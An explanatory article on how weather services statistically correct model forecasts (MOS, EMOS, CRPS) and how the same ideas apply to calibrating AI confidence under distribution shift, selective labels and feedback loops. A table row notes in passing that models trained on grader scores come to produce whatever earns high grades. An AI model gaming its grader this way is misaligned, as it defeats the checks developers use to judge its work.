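# What weather forecast post-processing teaches about correcting AI outputs under distribution shift

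## How weather services correct their models, and the parallel with AI

Statistical post-processing adjusts a weather model's forecasts using rules based on its past errors. Weather services have used it since the 1960s. Anyone who relies on numbers from an AI system, such as a classifier's probabilities or the confidence a language model attaches to an answer, faces the same problem of correcting a model's errors. In the simplest case, a model's temperature forecasts for a station in a valley are 3 degrees too cold day after day. A forecaster can add 3 degrees to each new forecast without changing the model.

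The model's own figure is the raw output, and "add 3" is the correction. The correction is derived from forecast-outcome pairs, each consisting of an archived forecast and the temperature later measured. The period these pairs cover is the training window. *Statistical Post-Processing Background*, from the US weather agency NOAA, divides the work into a training phase, which reduces past discrepancies to a set of parameters (here just the number 3), and a production phase, which applies them to today's forecast. Developers call the observations a "proxy for truth" because thermometers err too. According to NOAA, they also like to say that the job is 10 percent science, 10 percent statistics and 80 percent bookkeeping.

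### Why forecasts err in a regular way

A real model's errors vary from day to day. Suppose five forecasts are too cold by 5, 1, 3, 4 and 2 degrees. The average error, 3 degrees, is the systematic error, or bias. Adding 3 degrees to each forecast leaves errors of 2 cold, 2 warm, 0, 1 cold and 1 warm, and the mean squared error falls from 11 to 2. The difference of 9 is the square of the bias. The remaining 2 is random error, which no constant correction can remove.

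Both kinds of error have known causes. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, trace forecast errors to the model's starting state, the conditions at its boundaries and flaws in its structure. Errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs, differently each day, until the forecast has no skill. Structural flaws tend to recur, and many are local. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, points out that models represent the real terrain poorly. A physics-based model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid, and even a leading global model has grid points about 9 kilometres apart, which is too coarse to show a narrow valley. If the model's ground is 460 metres above the real valley floor, then at the usual cooling of 6.5 degrees per kilometre, the height difference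 alone makes the forecast 3 degrees too cold.

Weather services also build better models, but that takes years, even a finer grid flattens some valleys, and a model change that helps one station alters the forecast everywhere else. A correction needs only a handful of coefficients, and the gain can be large. For 24-hour temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997, Kalnay gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.36 degrees before correction and 2.29 after, which removes more than four fifths of the mean squared error. Those figures come from a single summer, few stations and an old model, so one should not expect the same gain today. *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts* (2015) started from the expectation that the gain would shrink as the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) improved. Vannitsem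 and colleagues cite that paper for the view that correction still helps, however sophisticated the model.

This also holds for weather models that are themselves AI. Since July 2025 ECMWF has run an AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two systems' wind-speed forecasts at 9,246 stations over the following five months. The raw physics forecasts were clearly better at every forecast range. Correction significantly improved both systems and narrowed the gap between them considerably, with the physics model keeping its lead mainly at short range. So a large part of the AI model's deficit came from systematic errors that correction could remove. Vannitsem and colleagues stress that correction cannot supply information that the inputs lack. For example, it cannot fix a forecast that puts a storm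 in the wrong country.

### Perfect prog, MOS and ensembles

The history of post-processing starts before computer forecasts, as Glahn recounts in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*. In the 1940s, William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related winter precipitation in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the upper air for the same five days. When he tested the method on new cases using the observed maps, it picked the right precipitation category about two times in three. With maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right about one time in four, worse than the official forecaster. Klein concluded that the method was sound and that the forecast maps had to improve.

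His approach became known as perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis". The method is to fit a regression (a formula that estimates one quantity from others) on observations alone, then feed it model output as if that output were perfect. The usual reference is a 1959 paper by Klein and colleagues.

Bob Glahn, who wrote that history, and his colleague Dale Lowry instead related the observed weather to one particular model's forecasts, and called the result model output statistics, or MOS. The first product, in June 1968, was a very simple estimate of surface wind for 105 stations in the eastern United States. In January 1972, MOS rain probabilities replaced a national chart that forecasters had prepared by hand, and the paper that defined the method followed later that year.

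Unlike perfect prog, MOS corrects for the model's bias and for its loss of skill at longer lead times. If the model runs cold in the upper air, a perfect-prog equation passes that error on to the station forecast, because it is fitted to observations, which don't contain the model's bias. Suppose also that each extra degree in the upper air brings one extra degree at the station, but that when the model predicts 4 degrees of extra warmth five days ahead, only 2 occur on average. MOS learns to halve the predicted warmth, while perfect prog forecasts the full 4 degrees. Kalnay notes that perfect prog has been little used except for very short forecasts.

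The drawback is that a MOS equation is specific to one model. Glahn and Lowry wrote in a 1968 paper, quoted in Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, that the method "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model", and that the model should therefore have changed little between the collection of the sample and its use. Four years later they called samples of model output "a perishable commodity". Perfect prog equations are not specific to one model. In March 1970 the Weather Bureau used a newer model's output in Klein's temperature equations without changing any coefficients, and the forecasts improved enough to replace those made by hand. A few months earlier, a change to the same model had forced Glahn's group to drop its output from their MOS rain equations.

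Most corrections of AI outputs are MOS in this sense, since the developer fits them to the record of one model. An AI version of perfect prog is conceivable, though the analogy is untested. A developer could use verified hospital records to learn how symptoms relate to diagnoses, then apply that relation to the symptoms a language model extracts from a doctor's notes. The relation would still hold if the language model changed, but it would pass on every extraction error.

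Early MOS worked from a single model run. In 1992 ECMWF and its US counterpart began to run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model versions. The spread of these forecasts indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) notes that raw ensembles are frequently biased and too narrow, especially near the ground. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) extended MOS to deal with both faults. Its method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), turns the ensemble's mean and spread into a full probability distribution. On two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, the central estimate from EMOS had a root-mean-square error 9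 percent lower than that of an ensemble corrected only for bias.

EMOS is still in use. ECMWF tested several methods on its own forecasts and found EMOS the best, and *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies it separately to a physics ensemble and an AI ensemble before blending the two.

### What makes a probability forecast good

A single temperature forecast is easy to score by how many degrees it was off. Scoring probability forecasts requires more terms, all of which apply unchanged to AI.

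Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With calibrated forecasts, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated language model is correct on about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70 percent confidence.

Sharpness is how narrow or decisive the forecasts are, whether or not they are right. A forecast of "18 to 20 degrees" is sharper than one of "10 to 28 degrees". Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but nearly useless. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts and found that such a forecaster passed the standard graphical check of calibration as well as an ideal one did, with distributions about 40 percent wider. In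 *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025), the raw ensemble had the narrowest intervals of all the methods compared but was not calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, a goal that meteorologists widely follow.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. If a service issues 100 intervals at the 90 percent level, about 90 should contain the outcome. For the range of an ensemble, the target depends on the number of members. If five members and the observation are statistically alike, the observation is equally likely to have any of the six ranks, so it falls between the lowest and highest members four times in six, or 66.7 percent of the time. For 50 members the figure is 96 percent. In the 2005 paper, the EMOS intervals for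 air pressure had a target of 66.7 percent and covered 65.9 percent of outcomes.

To rank forecasts, meteorologists want a single score that rewards both calibration and sharpness. For yes-or-no events, they usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by stating that probability and 0.25 by exaggerating it to 90 percent. A score is called proper if forecasters can expect their best average result when they state what they believe.

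The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to quantities such as temperature. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the temperature is above 8 degrees, above 8.1, and so on. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so "10 degrees" scores 2 when the outcome is 12. A forecast that gives equal chances to 8 and 12 scores 1 for the same outcome.

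### Model change and world change

A correction relies on future errors resembling past ones. This can fail when the model's components change or when climatic conditions are unusual, and NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists both among the things that MOS does not account for.

A model change is an upgrade or replacement of the system that produces the raw output. ECMWF introduced version 48r1 of its physics model in June 2023, and by the summer of 2025 it was running 49r1. An AI provider does the same when it puts a new version behind an existing product. The valley and its thermometer haven't changed, but the new model may be only 1 degree too cold there. The old rule still adds 3 degrees, so the corrected forecast is 2 degrees too warm. To anticipate such errors, services can run the new model alongside the old one before the switch (a parallel run) or run it on old cases to give it a past record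 (a reforecast).

In a world change, the model stays the same but the inputs, the frequency of the outcomes, or the link between the two changes. Statisticians distinguish these three kinds of change, and the distinction matters because each makes a correction fail in a different way.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose the valley forecast is 5 degrees too cold on clear nights and 1 degree too cold on cloudy ones. If the two are equally common, adding 3 degrees is right on average. In a winter when four nights out of five are clear, the average error rises to 4.2 degrees, so the corrected forecast is still 1.2 degrees too cold, even though the error on each kind of night is unchanged. A rule with separate corrections for clear and cloudy nights would still work. Similarly, a developer might fit a confidence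 correction for an AI assistant on general-knowledge questions, then gain a law firm as a customer. The assistant's accuracy on each type of question is unchanged, but most of the questions are now of a type it more often gets wrong.

Under label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent, but the distribution of model outputs for each outcome stays the same. If rain falls on 40 percent of days in a wet season instead of the usual 20, and the raw outputs for wet days and for dry days are distributed as before, a previously calibrated forecast of 50 percent should be raised to about 73 percent. A fraud detector has the same problem when the share of fraudulent payments doubles but individual frauds look no different.

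In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. If a town paves the field around a weather station, the same air mass produces a higher thermometer reading. If a country elects a new president, an unchanged language model still names the previous one, as confidently as before.

Real events often combine these shifts. A long heat wave brings inputs that are rare in the archive (covariate shift). It also dries the soil, so the same upper-air pattern produces a hotter afternoon than it did in spring (concept shift).

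The table pairs the weather terms with their nearest AI counterparts. Several of the pairs are loose.

| Weather | AI | How close is the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | Raw probability, confidence or numerical estimate | Close |
| Station reading | Verified answer or label | Loose: a thermometer reports every day, while nobody checks many AI outputs, and graders can disagree |
| Station | User group or type of task | Loose: a station stays in one place, while users change what they ask |
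| Ensemble | Repeated samples from one model on the same question | Loose: ensemble members represent uncertainty about the real atmosphere; samples can all agree on the same mistake |
| Model upgrade | New model version | Close in its effect on the correction; loose in practice if the provider gives no notice |
| Reforecast | New version run on old questions | Loose: the new version may have seen the answers in training |
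| Unusual season | New topics, new users or new facts | Loose: seasons return, and most changes in use do not |

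## Checking that an AI output can be corrected from its record

Before fitting a correction, a developer has to check whether the record can support one. Weather forecasters seldom need to check, because their work meets five conditions almost automatically. The forecast is a number or a probability, so it can be adjusted. Someone observes the outcome of every forecast soon afterward. Many similar cases recur. The forecast does not change the weather, and nobody adapts to defeat the correction.

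The thermometer at the valley station records the next day's temperature whether the forecast was good or bad, so a year yields 365 forecast-outcome pairs. The forecast does not affect the temperature, and nobody gains by fooling the rule that adds 3 degrees. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses weather as its example of a system in which predictions do not affect outcomes, and contrasts it with intensive care, where doctors act on predictions.

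The table checks four common AI outputs against the conditions.

| AI output | Number or probability? | Outcome observed soon, for every case? | Similar cases in quantity? | Outcome unaffected by the output? | Nobody adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's stated confidence | Yes, if the developer asks for one | **No:** users check few answers | Yes, for common types of question | Mostly: confidence does not change whether the answer is right | Mostly |
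| Model grading other models' answers | Yes, though 7 out of 10 is not a probability | **No:** people must supply a reference grade, and they disagree | Yes | **Not for later answers**, if developers train models on the grades | **No**, if developers train on the grades: models come to produce whatever earns high ones |
| Harmful-content classifier | Yes | **No:** moderators read only some posts | Yes | Mostly: removing a post does not change whether it was harmful | **No:** posters reword to get through |
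| Hospital risk score | Yes | **Partly:** outcomes can take weeks, and doctors test only some patients | Yes, for common illnesses | **No:** doctors treat patients with high scores | Mostly |

Stated confidence is the best candidate for correction, although it fails one condition. A developer can fix that by paying people to check a random sample of answers. The verdicts on the grading model are inferred from how developers use such graders, not measured.

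Even an outcome that a hospital records for every patient may be an unreliable measure to check predictions against. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, which the hospitals had labelled from discharge codes. It suggests this may be because coding practice varies, whereas the kidney-injury labels came from laboratory values, which are less likely to change.

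### Outcomes observed for only some cases

Doctors learn whether an artery is blocked only if they order the test, and moderators learn whether a post breaks the rules only if they read it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which cases are labeled. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, hiring, policing, child welfare and social media moderation.

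Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 posts a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and 300 of them are. The classifier is calibrated on these posts and needs no correction. But moderators label only the posts that users report, and users report 80 percent of the harmful posts and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The record holds 240 harmful posts and 140 harmless ones, so 63 percent of the labelled posts are harmful. A correction fitted to this record would wrongly raise each 30 percent estimate to 63 percent.

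The bias arises because reporting depends on the outcome. If moderators instead read a random half of the posts scored at 30 percent, they would find about 150 harmful ones in 500, and the correction would keep the score at 30 percent. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated both situations with a perfectly calibrated model. When the chance of a label depended only on the model's inputs, calibration estimates from the labelled cases stayed accurate, though they were noisier where labels were scarce. When that chance depended on the outcome, the same model appeared to overstate or understate the risk.

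Weighting removes the bias if the developer knows the chances of selection. Counting each harmful post 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each harmless one 1/0.2 = 5 times restores the original 300 and 700. These chances are usually unknown, so Corbin and colleagues propose setting some of them deliberately. They trained three models to flag hospital laboratory tests with predictable results, so that doctors could skip them. Each skipped test removes an easy case from the record. In a simulated deployment, the models' measured ability to separate normal from abnormal results fell by up to 20 percent, though their real ability had not changed. Withholding a random 5 percent of the alerts and counting each result obtained that way 20 times recovered the true performance, although the estimate becomes noisier when a smaller share of alerts is withheld. A company that sends only low-confidence AI answers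 to human checkers could do the same by also sending a few high-confidence ones at random.

Selection does more damage when it depends on information the model lacks. Suppose 5 percent of patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) have a dangerous condition that the ECG cannot show. Going by symptoms, doctors test 90 percent of the patients who have the condition and 10 percent of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, they test 45 who are ill and 95 who are not, so 32 percent of the tested patients are ill, compared with 0.6 percent of the untested. Suppose 20 percent of patients with abnormal ECGs are ill, and doctors test nearly all of them. In the record of tested patients, a normal ECG then appears to indicate a higher risk than an abnormal one.

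Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal of this kind in data from a US emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on examined patients, but only 0.38 to 0.48 on untested patients, for whom the outcome was major heart problems or death within 30 days. The different outcomes make the comparison inexact, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that untested patients with higher predicted risk tended to do better. A correction fitted to the examined patients would carry the wrong ranking over to untested patients.

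Weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal in the simulations. Weighting by the true chances of selection did, but those chances depended on information outside the ECG. In the real data, changing what the model predicted helped. A model trained to detect acutely blocked arteries, which do tend to show on an ECG, scored 0.71 on the untested patients.

Sometimes a treatment decision prevents the outcome from being observed, and no extra testing can recover it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with this problem in forecasts of neurological recovery. For patients whose outcomes are missing, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Using these guesses is better than leaving those patients out, but a correction fitted to them will also reproduce the experts' errors.

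### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is performative when it influences the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A service that predicts light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it, which makes the prediction wrong. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performativity occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too strong, since a prediction nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, but it is a sensible default assumption for any score that guides decisions.

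Suppose a hospital score predicts a 40 percent risk of septic shock for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would suffer it if untreated. Doctors treat patients whose displayed risk is above 30 percent, so they treat all 100. Treatment halves the risk, and 20 suffer shock. The record now pairs a raw output of 40 percent with an observed frequency of 20 percent. A correction fitted to this record will display a 20 percent risk for the next 100 such patients. Doctors will leave them untreated, and 40 will suffer shock. The next refit will raise the displayed risk back to 40 percent, and the cycle will repeat.

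The result is less erratic if doctors respond gradually. If the frequency of shock is 40 percent minus half the displayed risk, successive refits display 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 percent, and settle near 26.7. Each point of displayed risk moves the outcome by half a point, so the distance from 26.7 halves with every refit. If it moved the outcome by more than a point, the swings would grow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general theorem that, for well-behaved measures of error, repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

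Refitting converges to a displayed risk of 26.7 percent, which is calibrated, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk without treatment, which is still 40 percent. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the same end point, where a refitted score estimates the risk that remains after the interventions it has prompted. It concludes that plain refitting is sound if nobody acts on the score.

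The feedback can also make the forecast appear correct. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives a 9 percent chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital doesn't give them ECMO, and they die. Recalibrating the model on these outcomes lowers its estimate to 0 percent, even if better machines could by then have saved some of these patients.

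So good calibration after deployment can be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the new score leads them to treat only some patients. If the score is calibrated before and after its introduction, then treatment made no difference wherever the score changed it. In the septic shock example, the drop from 40 to 20 is the benefit of treatment, and correcting the score to match the drop takes that benefit away.

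Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find forecasts that remain calibrated despite influencing the outcomes, even when people respond abruptly. In the example with the 30 percent threshold, no single forecast comes true, because a forecast of 40 percent leads to a rate of 20 percent, and a forecast of 20 percent leads to a rate of 40 percent. Forecasts that varied at random between just below and just above 30 percent would be right on average, but only because half the patients would be denied treatment by chance. Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The main obstacle is therefore that calibration, though achievable, stops being a useful goal.

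A better goal is to predict what will happen under a specified treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this, but note that it ideally requires data from randomised trials, and otherwise requires strong assumptions about how doctors chose which patients to treat. Withholding alerts at random would supply such data, but while this is easy to defend for alerts about redundant blood tests, it is very hard to defend for alerts about septic shock.

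Opponents who adapt are a hostile version of the same problem, and meteorology has no experience with them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as performative, because attackers change an input as little as possible to get a different result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts that a classifier scores at 20 percent are harmful, so the correction lowers their score to 10 percent. Spammers then reword 300 harmful posts so that the classifier scores them at 20 percent instead of 90. Now 400 of the 1,300 posts scored at 20 percent are harmful, or 31 percent, but the correction still gives 10 percent. Refitting it would raise the corrected score to 31 percent for all of these posts, including the 900 harmless ones, and the spammers could reword again. Doctors' habits may be stable enough to model, but spammers have a reason to change theirs after every refit.

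### What no correction can add

Even with a complete and unbiased record, a correction cannot supply missing information, as with the storm forecast in the wrong country. Suppose a language model answers ten questions with 90 percent confidence and gets six right. A correction based only on that confidence must treat all ten alike, so it can do no better than lower each to 60 percent. This improves the average Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, but four answers are still wrong and the user still can't tell which.

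In meteorology, resolution is a forecast's ability to separate cases with different outcomes. Vannitsem and colleagues describe a method that replaces each forecast probability with the frequency observed after it, which makes the forecasts reliable while preserving their resolution. They also warn that calibration sometimes reduces resolution. To increase resolution, a developer has to add new information, such as the type of question or a second model's answer.

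### Correcting with few or no labels

Many AI outputs fail this check only because nobody records whether they were right. Methods that work without these labels are therefore attractive, but each one replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, assume that the developer has a second, weaker model that is already calibrated. In their example, both models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The strong model gives a 10 percent chance on half the occasions and 70 percent on the other half, an average of 40 percent. The weak model always gives 50 percent. If the weak model is calibrated, the investment doubles half the time, so the strong model's forecasts must be too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, here by raising the forecasts to 20 and 80 percent.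 This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 on average, whichever occasions are the successes. Conversely, they proved that if both models could be calibrated at once, no change to the strong model's forecasts is guaranteed to help.

Training a language model to follow instructions tends to make it more accurate but overconfident, while the base model it started from is often better calibrated. The method therefore used the base versions of three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to correct the instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On one benchmark, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral-3-8B. Both results beat a standard correction fitted with labels, which reached 0.043 and 0.045. For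 Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, compared with 0.036 with labels, because its base model was a less informative reference. Since the method re-estimates the probabilities of all the options, it can occasionally change an answer, but the largest gain in accuracy on the two main benchmarks was about 0.2 percentage points.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) takes the other approach. It has the same model answer each unlabelled question twice, independently, and records only whether the answers agree. A single result is not very informative, so the developer fits the correction to many. If the two answers agree on 65 of 100 questions where the raw confidence is about 90 percent, the correction lowers that confidence to 65 percent. After the fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only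 once.

They tested this on nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations, using 400 unlabelled questions for each fit. When the models had to state their confidence in words, the average ECE was 0.268. Confidence computed from the probabilities of all the words in the response, including the reasoning, had an ECE of 0.197, which the agreement correction reduced to 0.069. The AUROC did not improve (0.655 before, 0.647 after), as expected, since the correction adds no information. A version that first learned a new confidence score from the model's internal state raised the AUROC to 0.708, with an ECE of 0.084. Fitting a two-stage version of this kind to correctness labels instead of agreement gave an AUROC of 0.732 and an ECE of 0.051.

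The correction assumes that a model is more likely to be right when its two answers agree, which fails when the model is consistently wrong. A language model that still names a country's previous president will probably name the same person both times, and the correction will assign high confidence to the wrong answer. The correction also transfers poorly to new questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one set of mathematics questions and applied it to another, the expected calibration error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected confidence.

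They also found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models, which casts doubt on the pattern that Kong and colleagues rely on. Developers who use a closed model also often have no access to its base version. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the weaker model's calibration on a small labelled set, and the agreement method should be checked the same way. The labelled questions should be a random sample of those that users ask, since a sample of complaints would reintroduce the bias of selective labels.

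## Fitting a correction to past errors

Once a developer has a usable record, they can fit the correction. Meteorologists do this by regression, using MOS to correct a single number and EMOS to produce a full probability distribution. The usual corrections for AI confidence are simpler methods of the same kind.

### MOS step by step

The first thing to choose is the outcome, which has to be one specific measurement, such as the 6 a.m. temperature at the valley station, forecast 24 hours ahead.

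Developers must also choose the predictors, the quantities that go into the equation. The obvious one is the model's own temperature forecast for the station. Kalnay also lists the model's humidity and wind at any grid point and height, the latitude, the time of year and recent observations. These are far too many to use together, so developers screen them. They start with the single predictor that best explains past outcomes, then keep adding whichever one most reduces the remaining error until no candidate helps much. A typical MOS equation ends up with 10 to 20 predictors.

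The equation itself is a weighted sum:

forecast = b₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b_J h_J

Here the h's are the predictors and the b's are coefficients chosen to minimize the sum of squared errors over the training window. The exact solution is b = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, where each row of the matrix H holds the predictors for one past case (with a 1 in front for the constant) and y lists the outcomes.

Recall the valley forecast that was 5 degrees too cold on clear nights and 1 degree too cold on cloudy ones. If screening selects the model's temperature and its cloud cover, the regression will find something close to

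station temperature = 5 + model temperature − 0.04 × cloud cover in percent.

When the model predicts 4 degrees, the corrected forecast is 9 degrees under a clear sky and 5 under full cloud. Applying the correction in production requires only this arithmetic.

Developers fit a separate equation for each lead time, because a five-day forecast has different errors from a one-day forecast. The US weather service also fits the cool season (October to March) and the warm season (April to September) separately. Each split makes the equation more specific but leaves fewer cases to fit it on. To add cases, the service pools stations into 4 to 10 fairly uniform regions.

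With too few cases, a regression fits noise. If there are 30 days of data and 20 predictors, there are only nine more cases than coefficients, counting the intercept, and the fit will look excellent on those 30 days and poor on the next 30. Kalnay's safeguard is to withhold a tenth of the record, fit on the rest, and score the withheld part, doing this ten times with a different tenth each time. An AI developer who does this should withhold whole topics or whole weeks, because the test is too easy if near-copies of a question fall on both sides of the split.

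A very simple equation often achieves most of the gain. In Kalnay's comparison at eight US stations, the raw error was 5.36 degrees, and MOS reduced it to 2.29. A regression with two coefficients, using only the model's temperature, reduced it to 2.67, though that figure is a little low because it was measured on the same days used to fit the regression.

### Why corrected forecasts drift towards the average

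In the earlier example, MOS halved a warm spell predicted five days ahead. This shrinking happens in any least-squares regression, and the amount depends on the correlation r between forecasts and outcomes. If both vary equally around the same long-run average, the best slope is r. When the model predicts 10 degrees above average, the corrected forecast is 9 degrees above if r is 0.9, and 5 degrees above if r is 0.5. If r is 0, the model's output gives no information about the outcome, and the corrected forecast is the seasonal average.

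If σ² is the variance of the outcomes, the expected squared error is 2(1 − r)σ² for the raw forecast and (1 − r²)σ² for the corrected one. For temperatures that typically vary by 5 degrees, the errors compare as follows.

| Correlation r | Raw typical error (degrees) | Corrected typical error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

The pull towards the average hardly matters at short range but matters a lot at long range, because a model that has lost all skill still predicts warm and cold spells, which are unrelated to the ones that occur. Kalnay gives the same limits, with the squared error of a raw forecast approaching twice the natural variance plus the square of the bias, and that of MOS approaching the natural variance alone.

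Fitted corrections also pull AI outputs towards the average. Suppose a language model estimates how many hours a programming task will take, and its estimates correlate only weakly with the hours people then spend. A fitted correction will move nearly every estimate towards the average time spent on a task. Users may find the narrower range disappointing, but most of the variation in the original estimates was noise.

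### EMOS in full

EMOS takes two inputs from the ensemble: the mean m of its members and their variance s². For temperature, it assumes that

outcome ~ Normal(a + b·m, c + d·s²),

where the first term is the mean of the distribution and the second is its variance. The coefficients a and b do the work of MOS, removing bias and shrinking the forecast where skill is low. The other two set the uncertainty. Gneiting and colleagues started from the observation that ensembles typically have larger errors on days when their members disagree, and d determines how much weight that disagreement gets. The constant c adds uncertainty that is present even when all members agree, for instance because the grid is too coarse to show the valley.

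Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1, and the fit has given a = −1.2, b = 1.02, c = 1 and d = 1.5. The corrected mean is −1.2 + 1.02 × 20 = 19.2. The corrected variance is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.58. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from about 16.6 to 21.8 degrees. The raw ensemble, treated as a normal distribution, gives 18.4 to 21.6.

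On another day the ensemble mean is again 20, but the members are more spread out, with a variance of 4. The corrected variance is now 7, and the interval runs from 14.8 to 23.6. The centre and the coefficients are the same as before, but the forecast is much less certain.

Squared error can't be used to fit all four coefficients, because it depends only on the centre of the distribution and says nothing about c and d. EMOS therefore minimises the average CRPS over the training window. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, give the formula

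CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (outcome − μ)/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and φ(z) is its density there. If the temperature on the first day turns out to be 18, the raw forecast scores 1.45 and the corrected one 0.72. If it turns out to be 20, the raw forecast does better, 0.23 against 0.53, because it was both right and confident. The fit weighs many such days against each other. A wide distribution wins only if outcomes like 18 are common enough.

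No exact solution exists here, so a search algorithm adjusts the coefficients until the score stops improving. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* stops the search after 200 steps to save computing time, and keeps c and d positive so that the variance can't become negative. Other quantities need other distributions. Wind speed can't fall below zero, so Kocsis and Baran use a normal distribution cut off at zero. Rainfall needs a distribution that gives exactly zero its own probability, to account for dry days.

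How finely to split the record matters as much for EMOS as for MOS. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, Lakatos (2026) compared the options on two-day temperature forecasts at 99 German stations, treating 30 of them as having no record. The benchmark was a neural network with the same inputs. At the stations with records, EMOS fitted to each station alone had a CRPS 14.7 percent better than the benchmark, while a single EMOS for all stations was only 1.4 percent better. At the other 30, the single EMOS was 2.5 percent better than the benchmark, while EMOS with coefficients borrowed from the most similar station was 4.5 percent worse. For wind, local EMOS was 27 percent better than the benchmark at stations with records and 27 percent worse at the other stations.

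By analogy, an AI provider would fit a separate correction for each customer with a long record of checked answers, and give new customers a correction fitted to all customers' pooled records. The reasoning isn't specific to weather, but nobody seems to have tested this approach for AI as Lakatos did for weather forecasts.

Correction usually makes intervals wider, and often it should. In Lakatos's data, the range of the raw ensemble should have contained 96 percent of the observed temperatures but contained only 58 percent. Local EMOS raised this to 97 percent, and the average interval grew from 3.0 to 6.8 degrees. Baran and Mihalina tried to narrow the intervals by adding a width penalty to the CRPS when training neural networks for the same task. Intervals became 8 to 12.5 percent narrower without a worse CRPS, but coverage fell slightly. This penalty needs care because the CRPS is no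 longer a proper score once it is added, so a large enough penalty will produce overconfident forecasts.

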